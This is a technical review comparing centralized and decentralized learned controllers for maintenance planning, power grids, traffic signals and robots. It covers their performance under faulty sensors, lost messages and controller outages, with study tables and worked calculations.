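This means researchers can calculate the performance lost to decentralization only for systems small enough to have a known central optimum, and those systems don't need decentralized control. Earlier maintenance studies had trained agents for up to 100 components, but could compare them only with hand-written rules.

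### Measuring the price on a small system

Bhustali and colleagues chose a system of four components, the largest their central solver could handle. Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and deteriorates at random at its own rate. Each has its own agent, which does nothing, inspects or repairs at each step. Inspections are sometimes wrong, so the agent works from the probabilities that its component is in each state. A repair costs between 30 and 90, an inspection between 3 and 8, and a system failure 750. Any step with an intervention adds a charge of 4.

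The experiments varied how many of the four components the system needs to keep running, from all four (no redundancy) down to any one. The baseline was a centralized policy from SARSOP, a conventional planning program that uses an exact model of the system. Seven multi-agent learning algorithms and two learned central controllers were each trained ten times, and their best runs were compared with this baseline. The last three columns show the extra cost over the baseline. The multi-agent figures are averages across all seven algorithms, and the learned central controller shown is the more stable of the two.

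| Components needed | Cost under near-optimal central policy | Multi-agent algorithms | Learned central controller | Best hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 22% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 18% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 15% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 10.3% | 0.8% | 39% |

The loss from decentralization rises with redundancy, as the pump game suggests. When any one component is enough, the best multi-agent algorithm lost 6.3 percent. In the second row, the learned central controller did slightly worse than the separate agents, so the small losses there probably reflect imperfect learning in general. In the bottom row, the central controller nearly matched the yardstick, so decentralization is the likelier cause of the 10.3 percent loss.

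One of the seven algorithms gave every agent full information about all four components and had each choose its own action, but it still lost 6.8 percent in the bottom row. For this system, having agents choose separately seems to have hurt performance more than limiting their information did.

When only one component is needed, the near-optimal plan maintains components 1 and 2, which are the cheapest to repair, and lets the other two fail. The agents with full information went wrong by maintaining only component 2. In the best decentralized policy, agents 1 and 2 each repaired their own component every five steps, on staggered schedules, without inspecting anything or exchanging messages. This division of labour was much like the fixed roles in the game. Neither agent could see the other's component, so neither would notice if the other stopped repairing.

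These percentages are uncertain, partly because they use the best of ten runs, which makes the algorithms look better than they usually perform. In the bottom row, two of the ten runs of one algorithm, in which agents both trained and acted alone, ended at a cost of 222, more than four times the yardstick. The yardstick is also only near-optimal, because SARSOP reached its 48-hour limit before it could determine the lowest possible cost. According to its bounds, the true optimum in the bottom row could be as low as 43.7, which would make the best decentralized loss about 23 percent.

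The percentages also exaggerate the trend, because redundancy makes the whole system cheaper to run. In cost units, the average extra cost was about 2, 7, 8 and 5 from the top row to the bottom. These results are not a reason to avoid buying spare parts, since a redundant system under imperfect decentralized control costs about 56, far less than the 748 for a system without spares under nearly perfect central control.

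The task is planning inspections and repairs, which leaves time to compute decisions and has no queues or overloads that spread from one part to another. It is unknown whether the percentages would be similar for traffic signals or voltage controllers, or how large the loss from decentralization would be in larger systems.

### Comparisons on simulated power grids

Most of the evidence on real-time grid control comes from Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. A run ends when the grid blacks out, so the usual score is the share of the test period that the grid survives. The controllers and their data never fail in these tests, although some scenarios take power lines out of service.

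Marchesini and colleagues compared one agent that observes the whole grid with several agents that each run a region. The regional agents trained with system-wide information but acted on regional data. On a 14-substation grid, with switching as the only tool, the regional agents kept the power on for 79 percent of the period and the central agent for 38 percent. A central policy with the same actions available could have matched the regional agents, so the central agent did worse because it was hard to train. It had settled on a policy that changed the grid less and left the lines with less spare capacity.

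The order reversed on a 118-substation grid where the agents adjusted generators and batteries. This meant setting 69 numbers at each step, which is much easier to learn than choosing from thousands of switching patterns. The regional agents were ahead after 3 million training steps, but after about 10 million the central agent led by 67 percent to 58. The regional setup was only partly decentralized, because one of its agents saw the whole grid and set the conventional generators.

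Neither architecture learned to manage switching on the larger grid. Useful sequences of switches are so rare there that agents hardly ever find one by chance, and a change that relieves one region often overloads lines far away.

De Mol and colleagues, two of whom work for the Dutch grid operator TenneT, tried a design between centralized and decentralized control. When any line reaches 95 percent of its capacity, an agent for each substation proposes a new arrangement for its own equipment. A coordinator receives all the proposals along with the state of the whole grid and chooses one to carry out. Only the agent whose proposal is chosen gets a reward to learn from. In earlier designs, the coordinator chose a substation before knowing what its agent would propose.

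On the 14-substation grid, a single learned agent kept the grid running for 84 percent of the period, and learned substation agents under a learned coordinator did so for 93 percent. The best version, at 97 percent, used substation agents that simulate each of their options one step ahead and propose the one that most reduces the heaviest line load. Most of that performance came from simulation, since a program that simulated every option on the whole grid, with no learning, reached 96 percent. The coordinator mattered much more when the substation agents were learned. With a fixed rule that picked the most heavily loaded substation, the learned agents kept the grid running for only 19 percent of the period, no better than doing nothing. Adding random line outages brought every design below 15 percent.

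These scores come from the best training run of each design, and de Mol and colleagues stopped training when the learning curves had levelled off but not fully converged. The substation agents also observe the entire grid, so the design decentralizes decisions but not information.

*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) divides the information as well. Each of the 20 power lines on its 14-substation grid has an agent, and a learned manager picks which one acts. The agents share a graph neural network, a type that works on connected points, which adds data from neighbouring lines to each agent's own readings. The grid kept running for an average of 6,114 of 8,064 five-minute steps, against 647 with no control. Without the graph network, the agents had only their own lines' readings and the average fell to 785, little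 better than no control. Without training on demonstrations from a simulation-based expert program, it was 1,878.

The trained system needed 0.19 seconds per decision, compared with 2.56 for the expert program. Fabrizio and colleagues didn't test a single learned agent, so the study doesn't show whether dividing the work helped or hurt performance. They also point out that the manager still needs a view of the whole grid, which limits how far the design can grow.

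| Study and task | One central agent | Regional agents | Agents with a learned coordinator | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues, switching, 14 substations | 38% | 79% | not tested | 18% |
| Marchesini and colleagues, generators and batteries, 118 substations | 67% | 58% | not tested | 29% |
| de Mol and colleagues, switching, 14 substations | 84% | not tested | 93–97% | 19% |
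| Fabrizio and colleagues, switching, 14 substations | not tested | not tested | 76% | 8% |

The rows of this table are hard to compare. On grids of the same size, a central agent survived 38 percent of the period in one study and 84 percent in another, a wider gap than either study found between architectures. De Mol and colleagues helped all their agents with fixed rules that reconnected lines, restored the standard layout at night and activated the agents only when a line was close to overload. When Marchesini and colleagues added a similar activation rule to the switching task on their small grid, survival fell to about 20 percent, apparently because the regional agents had too few chances to train together. A buyer who sees a decentralized design beat a central one should ask how long the central one trained and what help each received.

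The size of the grid also matters. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2023) found that on a grid of only five substations, single-agent and multi-agent versions of one algorithm both reached the best possible score, but the single agent did so faster. With another algorithm, agents that learned independently were unstable, while agents that shared information during training reached the top score and stayed there.

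Hossain, Gautam and colleagues (2025), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, report a more conventional trade-off in voltage control. *Topology-aware Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* compares centralized and decentralized forms of one learned method on standard test networks. The centralized form was better at steadying the voltage and reducing power losses. The decentralized form computed its actions faster, and the researchers recommend it for large networks, where they expect the centralized form to be too slow.

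Decentralized control can perform almost as well as centralized control when agents exchange messages. *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (2020) reports that agents exchanging information over local links matched a single learned controller on three standard test networks. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), seven agents had to keep their combined use of grid electricity under a limit, and each agent's actions had no direct effect on the others' equipment. They used 44.887 kilowatt-hours when they agreed on a shared penalty by exchanging messages, and 44.888 when a central program calculated it. This case is about as favourable to decentralization as possible, because the agents had to agree on only one number and made their own decisions even in the "centralized"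 version.

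## Testing with faulty sensors and lost messages

A controller that works well with good data may do badly when a detector sticks or a radio link drops messages. Traffic signals are a convenient test case because several research teams have deliberately broken the sensors in a simulated town and measured the extra travel time. Most of the controllers tested are learned, and all of them set the lights junction by junction. None of the tests includes a centralized controller, so they show how decentralized and distributed designs degrade but not whether a centralized one would do better.

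### Sensors that fail in bursts

The crudest fault test sets a random share of readings to zero at every step. Real faults tend to last, since a detector with a cut cable stays dead until a crew repairs it. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, imitated this with a model that has two states, working and failed. At each step, a working sensor fails with probability 1 percent and a failed one recovers with probability 5 percent. While it is down, it reports an empty lane. In the long run as many sensors fail as recover, which fixes the share $f$ that is down at any moment:

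$$0.05f=0.01(1-f)\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.05}=\frac{1}{6}$$

An outage lasts 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average. The controller chose a signal every 10 seconds, so if each choice counts as one step, that is 200 seconds.

Scattered errors would be easier to handle than long outages, even with the same share of readings lost. If every reading had an independent one-in-six chance of going missing, the average gap would last 1.2 steps, or 12 seconds. A queue changes little in that time, so the last good value would be a good enough substitute. In a 200-second outage, at six cars a minute, 20 cars join the lane while its reading stays at zero. A zero reading gives the controller no reason to turn the light green, so the fault lengthens the queue as well as hiding it.

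Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated a single junction, with traffic demand taken from a real one, and gave the controller some protection against faults. For each signal phase (a set of movements that get a green together), it received only the longest queue among the lanes, so one failed lane detector often made no difference. It also received the time since each phase last had a green, which detector faults can't corrupt. During training they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the neural network so that it doesn't rely on any single input. The table gives average travel times in seconds for controllers that trained with the faults.

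| Fault | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Single lanes, outages of 20 steps | 315 | 222 |
| Single lanes, outages of 200 steps | 259 | 233 |
| Whole phases, outages of 20 steps | 355 | 286 |
| Whole phases, outages of 200 steps | 437 | 281 |

With no faults, the learned controller averaged 202 seconds, compared with 341 for fixed timing and 300 for a conventional controller that adjusts its green lights to arriving cars. When trained with dropout, the learned controller outperformed both even when its detectors were failing and the other two had perfect data. A learned controller trained without faults was erratic, and some of its runs went extremely badly.

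With the same one-sixth share of sensors down, the longer outages led to higher average travel times than the shorter ones in two of the four comparisons and lower times in the other two. Results varied more between runs in all four, which makes sense because each sensor has only about one long outage in a four-hour run, so the timing of that outage matters a lot.

The tests of these controllers used the same fault model as their training. A stricter test would use failure rates not included in training. It would also make some detectors fail together, since a storm or power cut usually disables detectors in more than one lane at once.

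### Missing lanes and lost messages

In *HALight*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated two districts of Hangzhou, Gudang with 16 junctions and Xiasha with 9. At the start of each simulated hour, every incoming lane had the same chance, between 0 and 40 percent, of reporting zero cars for that hour. The agents got no warning that a reading was missing.

HALight makes up for lost readings with memory and messages. The memory is a recurrent network, which passes a summary of earlier steps to the next decision. The summary can't include the queue in a lane whose sensor was dead from the start, but it can include how traffic in the other lanes has moved and which phases have had a green light. When Hu and colleagues replaced the recurrent layer with a non-recurrent one, typical waiting times went up.

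HALight's agents exchange messages only with their immediate neighbours. Every 10 seconds, each agent combines its own readings with what its neighbours sent at the previous step, giving more weight to the neighbours whose traffic matters most at that moment. It then sends out eight numbers between 0 and 1 that reflect its likely next action. HALight is therefore a distributed controller. Each junction has its own policy, though all the agents were trained with system-wide information.

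The table shows average travel times in seconds under heavy demand, by the share of lanes missing.

| Controller | Gudang, 0% | Gudang, 20% | Gudang, 40% | Xiasha, 0% | Xiasha, 20% | Xiasha, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALight (memory and messages) | 304 | 313 | 314 | 189 | 199 | 208 |
| Same training method, memory only | 305 | 367 | 392 | 190 | 217 | 213 |
| Simpler training method, memory only | 305 | 314 | 317 | 189 | 211 | 210 |
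| One policy shared by all junctions, memory only | 304 | 360 | failed to learn | 190 | 288 | failed to learn |
| Fixed timing | 333 | 333 | 333 | 212 | 212 | 212 |

The learned controllers perform almost identically when the data is good. With data missing from 40 percent of lanes, HALight performs about 3 percent worse in Gudang and 10 percent worse in Xiasha, where its lead over fixed timing shrinks to 4 seconds. The shared policy does worst, probably because the junctions have different layouts and each is missing data from different lanes.

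The second and third rows complicate the case for messages. Adding messages to HALight's own training method saves 77 seconds in Gudang, but a simpler training method without them comes within 3 seconds of HALight. Messages seem to have made up for a fragile training method, and a decentralized design with memory would have done nearly as well.

Hu and colleagues then disrupted the messages in Gudang, with heavy demand and 40 percent of lanes missing. They dropped up to half of the messages, delayed them by up to five steps, or sent them only every fifth step. Average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds in every case, although the agents had trained with perfect links. They conclude that HALight is robust to poor communication. This holds for the conditions they tested, but the messages probably reduced travel time by only a few seconds to begin with, so losing half of them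 could hardly make much difference. The delay result also suggests that the messages mattered little. A five-step delay is 50 seconds, and a car driving at 50 kilometres per hour covers one of Gudang's 600-metre blocks in about 43 seconds, so the message arrives after the car. A proper test of message loss needs a task in which the messages clearly matter, and it should include long interruptions as well as scattered losses.

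Hu and colleagues tested sensor faults that occur together. In Xiasha, each junction had up to a 30 percent chance of losing sensor data from all the lanes on one approach. Queues were shorter under HALight than under the two strongest baselines.

A centralized controller would have more to lose from the same bad links, because its readings must travel to the centre and its commands must travel back. If each message had an independent 50 percent chance of arriving, both would arrive only a quarter of the time. Late commands are a particular worry. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of mismatch between training and use on ten road networks, using controllers trained without them. Commands that took effect 20 to 60 seconds late did the most damage. The delay in the simulation came from a countdown at the junction, but a slow link from a central office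 would have a similar effect. The delay was also among the easiest faults to repair. Controllers that predicted the traffic at the moment the command would take effect recovered most of the loss, even when the real delay was three times the one they had assumed.

### When the learned controller falls behind a timer

Al Rafi and colleagues also disabled each lane's detector for the whole run, with a probability set between 5 and 70 percent. At one junction in Tempe, Arizona, a learned controller averaged 172 seconds when 5 percent of detectors failed and 169 seconds when 20 percent did. It performed much worse at higher failure rates, averaging 236 seconds at 50 percent and 425 seconds at 70 percent. Fixed timing would have given 198 seconds.

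Across all ten networks, dead detectors typically did less harm than the other sensing faults, such as random noise or detectors that cover only a short stretch of road. The standard remedies, including training on randomly corrupted readings, often gave worse results than leaving the controller unchanged. Rodrigues and Azevedo succeeded by training with simulated faults, but their controller trained and ran at one junction under one fault model. Such training evidently doesn't help everywhere, so buyers should see results with and without it on their own network.

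Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, found a similar limit. They trained controllers on small artificial road networks with complete data, then tested them in a model of Luxembourg with the speed and position of some vehicles deleted. With 60 percent of these data missing, two learned controllers gave travel times 10 and 16 percent longer than fixed timing. Their own design, which averages the outputs of two differently trained neural networks, gave travel times 8 percent shorter than fixed timing.

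Fixed timing uses no detectors, so detector failures don't affect its performance. That makes it a natural fallback, and it is sensible to switch to it once so much data is missing that the learned controller performs worse.

Missing data can also hurt some drivers more than others. *Using Reinforcement Learning with Partial Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2018) studied signals that detect only cars carrying a radio. Average waiting time fell even when few cars had radios, but it fell much more for the detected cars than for the rest. A broken detector may likewise delay drivers on one side street more than those in the rest of the town.

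### Missing some cars or missing whole lanes

A detector can also keep working but miss some of the traffic. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) separates the number of affected lanes from the share of cars missed in each, which a simple count of broken detectors mixes together.

The controller builds on max-pressure control, a conventional rule that gives a green light to the movements with the greatest difference between the traffic waiting and the traffic on the road ahead. One version of the rule uses queue lengths from detectors, and another uses travel times reported by connected vehicles, which send their positions by radio. A learned policy at each junction sets the weight of each version, and the rule then picks the signal phase. If one source of data disappears, a fixed instruction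 outside the learned policy switches the junction to the other source. If both disappear, it uses a preset fallback.

Zhu and Tan tested the effect of missed cars on a model of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China. When they raised the share of missed cars from 10 to 50 percent, with 30 percent of lanes affected, average delay rose from 193.5 to 220.5 seconds under the detector rule alone and from 164.2 to 167.7 seconds under the combined controller. With the share of missed cars held at 30 percent, raising the share of affected lanes from 10 to 50 percent increased delay only slightly under both.

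The likely reason is that max-pressure control depends mostly on which queue is longer. Suppose 20 cars wait on one road and 12 on the other. A detector that misses 30 percent of the 20 reports 14, and the longer queue still gets the green light. A detector that misses half reports 10, and the shorter queue gets it. If the detectors on both roads miss the same share of cars, the order of the queues doesn't change, so spreading a mild fault to more lanes does little further harm. A fault test that records only the number of faulty detectors would not show how much the size of the undercount matters. The result comes from lanes whose detectors still count most of the cars, and it may not hold when the detectors on whole lanes stop working.

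The combined controller was more robust because it had a second kind of measurement that detector faults don't affect. It needed no central coordination, since each junction chose its phase locally.

### Checking readings against one another

The best argument for pooling sensor readings is that they can be checked against each other, and in a power grid this check can be exact. Suppose three lines meet at a junction, with 50 megawatts flowing in on line A, 30 flowing in on line B and 80 flowing out on line C. Power can't pile up at the junction, so inflow must equal outflow. If the meter on line A reads 60, a program with all three readings finds 90 megawatts flowing in and 80 flowing out, and detects the 10-megawatt error at once. A controller with only line A's reading can't detect the error, because 60 is a plausible value.

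The mismatch alone doesn't identify the bad meter. Line A's meter may read 10 too high, but so may line B's, or line C's may read 10 too low. Grid operators deal with this through state estimation, a conventional calculation that finds the flows that best fit all the readings at once:

$$\min_x \sum_i \frac{\big(z_i-h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $x$ stands for the unknown flows, $z_i$ is the reading of meter $i$, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter should show if the flows were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's usual error, which is included to give accurate meters more weight.

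With only the three meters, all equally accurate, the best fit is 56.7 in on A, 26.7 in on B and 83.3 out on C. Every meter is then off by 3.3, so the fit can't show which one is faulty. With a fourth meter at the far end of line A, which reads 50 (ignoring the small loss along the line), the best fit becomes 54 on A, 28 on B and 82 on C. The faulty meter is now off by 6, the other meter on A by 4, and the remaining two by 2 each. The program discards the reading furthest from the fit and fits again, and the other three agree exactly on 50, 30 and 80. This check therefore needs spare meters as well as a place to combine their readings.

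The check misses any set of false readings that matches a physically possible set of flows. If an attacker sets both meters on line A to 60 and the one on line C to 90, the readings balance and the estimate is wrong by 10 megawatts with no misfit. The attacker in this example has to alter three of the four meters, so protecting a few well-chosen ones makes the attack harder. Accidental faults can also go undetected. If a software update makes every meter read 20 percent high, they show 60, 60, 36 and 96, which still balance.

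The check is looser for traffic because cars can sit on a road between two detectors, so the flows in and out need to match only over time. Small errors also add up. If 600 cars an hour use a road and the detector at its exit misses 5 percent of them, the count of cars on the road is 30 too high after an hour. A controller has to reset the count regularly, for example whenever a camera shows that the road is empty.

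Such checks don't always need a centre, because a local controller with meters on all three lines could do the first sum itself. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rebuild a traffic junction's lost readings from its surviving detectors, its recent readings and its last signal. On an hour of real data from twelve detector channels, half of them disabled, the rebuilt readings were much closer to the true ones than the damaged input was. In a simulated district of Jinan, China, with readings altered to mislead a learned controller, average travel time was 521 seconds without repair, 286 with repair and 428 with fixed signal timing. The gains were smaller in many other cases, and repair sometimes did worse than an older method. The method also needs another program to detect suspect readings.

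### How far one bad reading spreads

In a decentralized town, a stuck detector misleads one junction's controller. It affects other junctions only through traffic, when the queue that the controller fails to clear backs up into the next junction. This spillover can still matter. In a test by Shi and colleagues, where each junction had its own controller, missing data caused more extra delay on a network of 30 junctions than on one of 3. But they had trained the controllers on the small network, so part of the difference may come from the unfamiliar roads.

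In a distributed design, the error can also spread through messages. A HALight agent's message depends partly on the messages it has received, so the influence of one false reading can move at least one junction further every 10 seconds. It could cross the four-by-four Gudang grid from corner to corner within a minute, though it would probably be weak by then.

A centralized controller uses every reading in one calculation, so a single bad value can change the commands at all twenty junctions on the next step. In the grid example, the estimate for line B is also wrong, at 28 instead of 30, until the program discards the faulty meter on line A. Centralized control is therefore the most exposed to a bad reading but also has the best chance of catching it, and which matters more will depend on the quality of the check.

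No published study appears to have compared a centralized and a decentralized learned controller of the same infrastructure under identical sensor faults. The closest comparison is a robotics study, *Learning to crawl* (2025), which trained a simulated crawler with 12 suckers under different architectures, then made some of the suckers fail without allowing any relearning. The centralized version lost performance more slowly, apparently because each sucker responded to the state of the whole body. However, a failed sucker is more like broken equipment than a sensor giving false readings, and a crawler is very different from a power grid. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* leaves sensor failures to future work, and Bhustali and colleagues leave the robustness of their agents' learned coordination to future work.

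The missing experiment would take little extra work, because Song and colleagues already have centralized and decentralized controllers for the same simulated road with three junctions. A tester could use the two-state model to write one list of faults, with which detector fails, when, for how long and what false value it reports, and replay it against both controllers. Both would need the same amount of training with faults, and the links to and from the centre would have to drop messages at a realistic rate. The centralized controller should run both with and without a balance check on its readings, because the check alone might explain any advantage over the decentralized one.

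## Testing with a controller out of service

A controller that is out of service sends no commands, so the result depends on what its equipment does when commands stop. A controller with faulty data still sends commands, though they may be wrong. A fair test compares losing the central controller, or every link to it, with losing one local controller among many.

### When the commands stop

Holding the last command, reverting to a preset and stopping each suit some equipment and not others.

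| Equipment | Hold the last command | Revert to a preset | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Output stays right until demand changes | Output returns to schedule, whatever demand is doing | The grid loses its power |
| Traffic signal | One road keeps its green and the others wait | The lights run on a timer | The lights go dark |
| Warehouse robot | It keeps driving and may hit something | It drives to a parking spot, if the way is clear | It blocks the aisle |

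For generators, holding output constant works for the first few minutes and then gets steadily worse. Suppose the computer for a control area fails while demand is rising by 10 megawatts a minute. After half an hour, the area is 300 megawatts short. Governors limit the fall in frequency, but this uses up reserves needed for the next failure. Dispatchers then have to set output by hand until the outage ends.

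A traffic signal can't hold its last command for even a few minutes. If six cars a minute arrive at a red light that never changes, 60 are waiting after ten minutes. A timer in the cabinet prevents this, and the difference in travel time between a learned controller and a timer roughly measures the delay to drivers while the timer runs. In the fault-free tests by Hu and colleagues, travel times were 10 to 12 percent longer under fixed timing than under the learned controllers. At the single junction studied by Rodrigues and Azevedo, they were 69 percent longer. Those learned controllers were not centralized, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of losing a central one.

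When one cabinet fails, the failure affects one junction in the first seconds. Within minutes, the queue from that junction may reach the next one and block an exit there, even though the second junction's controller still works. The fault can last for hours because a technician has to drive to the cabinet.

Local outages are smaller than central ones but happen more often. Suppose that every computer is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. A centralized town with no backup loses all twenty junctions 1 percent of the time, so on average 0.2 junctions are out of service. A decentralized town has at least one cabinet out of service 18 percent of the time, but the average number of junctions out of service is the same, 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

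Decentralized control reduces the average harm if losing twenty junctions at once does more than twenty times the harm of losing one, as it probably does when queues run into each other. If harm grows with the square of the number lost, a 1% chance of losing all twenty gives the centralized town an average harm of 0.01 × 400 = 4, compared with about 0.24 for the decentralized one.

If the town has a second central computer and the two fail independently, both are down only 0.01 percent of the time, and the average harm falls to 0.04, below that of the decentralized town. The buyer has to ask whether the two would fail independently, even if they are in different places. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) describes how drone strikes in March disrupted Amazon's cloud data centres in both Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

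### A robot with a disabled arm

Direct comparisons of centralized and decentralized learned control with a part out of service are rare. One comes from robotics. Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Less Is More*, used a wheeled base carrying a jointed arm, which had to bring the tip of the arm to a target point. They trained three designs in the same simulator:

- one controller that receives every reading and commands both the base and the arm;
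- two controllers, one for the base and one for the arm, that each receive every reading;
- two controllers with limited inputs, each receiving the readings of its own part, the position of the arm's tip and the target.

The designs with full readings should learn in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient training, which shifts a policy toward actions that turned out better than average. If the base's and the arm's actions are random draws made independently, the probability of the joint action $\mathbf a$ is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions $a^i$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

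$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\mathbf a\mid s)\,A(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i\mid s)\,A(s,\mathbf a)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $s$ is the full state, and $A$ measures how much better than average the joint action was. The left side is the single controller's training signal, and the right side is the sum of the separate controllers' signals. Splitting a controller therefore makes little difference in theory unless the parts observe different things.

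Zhao and colleagues then ran the trained policies on the real robot without further training.

| Condition | One controller, all readings | Two controllers, all readings | Two controllers, limited readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Closest to the target, by a small margin | Reached the target | Nearly as close |
| Arm disabled | Did fairly well | Moved away from the target in all three trials | Closest to the target |
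| Arm disabled and starting in an unusual position | Sometimes failed | Failed to settle on the target | Succeeded consistently |

A second simulator gave the same pattern, with ten runs for each of three targets. According to a summary near the start of the paper, only the limited-input controllers succeeded when the arm was disabled. In the detailed results, however, the single controller clearly failed only when the arm also started out of place.

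The protection seems to have come from what each controller observed, not from having two controllers, since the pair with full readings did worst. The base's limited-input controller never received the arm's joint readings, so a frozen arm did not give it unfamiliar inputs, and it could drive until the tip reached the target. A controller with all the readings had to choose the base's motion from arm positions that may never have appeared in its training.

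Zhao and colleagues suspect that the pair with full readings failed because its two large networks needed more training data. That does not fit well with their description of the set-up, in which this design used one shared network. If they are right, the pair failed more because of its training than because of the broken arm.

A central computer could also run two limited-input policies side by side, and they should handle a dead arm equally well. Both would stop if that computer crashed. The experiment did not test such a crash, because the single controller kept running throughout and lost only its ability to move the arm.

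By contrast, the crawler results in *Learning to crawl* favor more centralized control. One sucker acting at random at each step slowed the centralized crawler by less than 10 percent and the distributed one by about 20 percent. When the sucker at the head failed permanently, the fully distributed version lost 60 percent of its speed, while a version with two control centres, each running half the body, lost less than 20 percent.

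The tasks may explain the difference. The robot's base could finish the job alone, so it did not need information about the arm. The crawler moves only if its suckers grip in a coordinated pattern, so the healthy suckers benefit from information about the whole body. Traffic signals and grids have some of both properties, so neither result can safely be applied to them. The crawler's control centres also never failed in the tests.

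### One command for two areas

Zhao and colleagues also give a grid example, with conventional controllers. Two areas, each with one generator, share a weak connecting line. Demand in area 1 jumps by one unit and stays there. In each area, $\Delta f$ is the distance of the frequency from its target. The decentralized rules are

$$u_1=-\Delta f_1-0.5\int\Delta f_1\,dt\qquad u_2=-\Delta f_2-0.5\int\Delta f_2\,dt$$

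and the centralized rule is

$$u_1=u_2=-(\Delta f_1+\Delta f_2)-0.5\int(\Delta f_1+\Delta f_2)\,dt$$

where $u$ is the command to a generator. The integral adds up past errors, so the command keeps changing until the error inside the integral reaches zero. Under the decentralized rules, both frequencies return to target. Generator 1 ends up producing one extra unit, and generator 2 goes back to normal.

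Under the centralized rule, the two errors only have to sum to zero. Both generators raise their output by half a unit, which is too little for area 1 and too much for area 2. The weak line carries only a small part of area 2's surplus to area 1. With the values Zhao and colleagues use, the gap between the frequencies settles at 1/(1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.83. Area 1 stays about 0.42 below target and area 2 about 0.42 above, although nothing had disturbed area 2. The gap persists because identical commands can't change the difference between the two areas.

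However, a central controller does not have to send identical commands. With separate settings for each generator, it could give the other area's readings zero weight and copy the decentralized rules exactly. The example is therefore evidence against pooling readings into one total, but it does not show that decentralized control is better in general.

The example doesn't include an outage, but the same equations can model one. Suppose a generator returns to its normal output when its controller fails, and demand in area 1 then jumps by one unit.

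| Controller out of service | Area 1 settles at | Area 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | 0.92 below target | 0.08 below target |
| Area 1's local controller | 0.91 below target | On target |
| Area 2's local controller | On target | On target |

The area that needs help performs almost equally badly whether it loses its own controller or the central one, because the areas here barely affect each other. The decentralized design protects the neighbouring area, and the design performs no worse if the failed controller is in the quiet area.

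If generator 1 holds its last command after its local controller fails, the harm comes after the extra demand ends instead of during it. If the generator was already covering that demand when the controller failed, the frequency stays on target until demand drops back to normal, and then area 1 ends up 0.91 above target.

### Emergencies on larger grids

Some grid emergencies leave no time for a person to take over. After a short circuit, stalled motors can hold the voltage down for several seconds. Operators use load shedding, which disconnects some customers so that the voltage can recover. In *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mukherjee, Huang and colleagues trained controllers for load shedding on a model grid with 39 connection points, 10 generators and three areas. Once the short circuit has cleared, the voltage has to reach 80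 percent of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90 percent within 0.5 seconds and 95 percent within 1.5 seconds.

In the layered design, each area has a learned controller that can cut load at two or three places, by up to 20 percent at a time. A learned coordinator receives the lowest voltage in each area and chooses which controllers act. Training took 2.29 hours, compared with 5.7 hours for a single controller for the whole grid. After a fault at connection point 16, the layered design restored every voltage, but the centralized controller did not. After other faults, the layered design sometimes scored the same as or slightly worse than the centralized controller, though voltages stayed within the limits.

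The comparison was uneven because the centralized controller's neural network was no larger than each of the four networks in the layered design. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that a centralized controller needs a larger network.

Mukherjee and colleagues warn that a failed control centre or link could make centralized load shedding ineffective, but they didn't test such a failure. Their own design also relies on a central coordinator to decide which controllers act. In one of their experiments, with a fault at point 15, the controller for that area acted alone and couldn't restore the voltage, which suggests what could happen without the coordinator. A safer default would be for all three area controllers to act whenever the coordinator isn't sending instructions. They expect that this might restore the voltage but disconnect more customers than necessary, which seems acceptable during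 an outage.

The grid design by Fabrizio and colleagues also depends on a manager, so its power-line agents need another rule for taking turns if the manager fails.

Restoring power after a storm takes hours, and the storm may also have cut communication links. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Microgrid Resilience Enhancement via Mobile Power Sources and Repair Crews*, trained agents to direct a mobile generator, a mobile battery and a repair crew without central dispatch. Each agent uses local information, such as nearby demand, traffic and its own battery charge. Every hour it decides whether to travel or work, and then where to go or what to do. The table gives average index scores over 31 test days on a network with 33 connection points. A higher index means better restoration.

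| Method | Resilience index | Computing time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Central optimizer with perfect knowledge of the day's uncertainties | 22.12 | 76 seconds |
| Decentralized agents, Wang and colleagues' design | 21.34 | 0.54 seconds |
| Decentralized agents, standard training with shared information | 20.15 | 0.49 seconds |
| Central optimizer that replans as the day goes on | 19.93 | 1,029 seconds |
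| Decentralized agents trained independently | 19.56 | 0.59 seconds |

The best decentralized design scored within 3.5 percent of a central optimizer that no real operator could have, and beat a more realistic central optimizer by 7 percent. Both central optimizers kept perfect communication links throughout, so the scores compare decentralized and central control in a damaged grid but don't measure the effect of losing the central controller.

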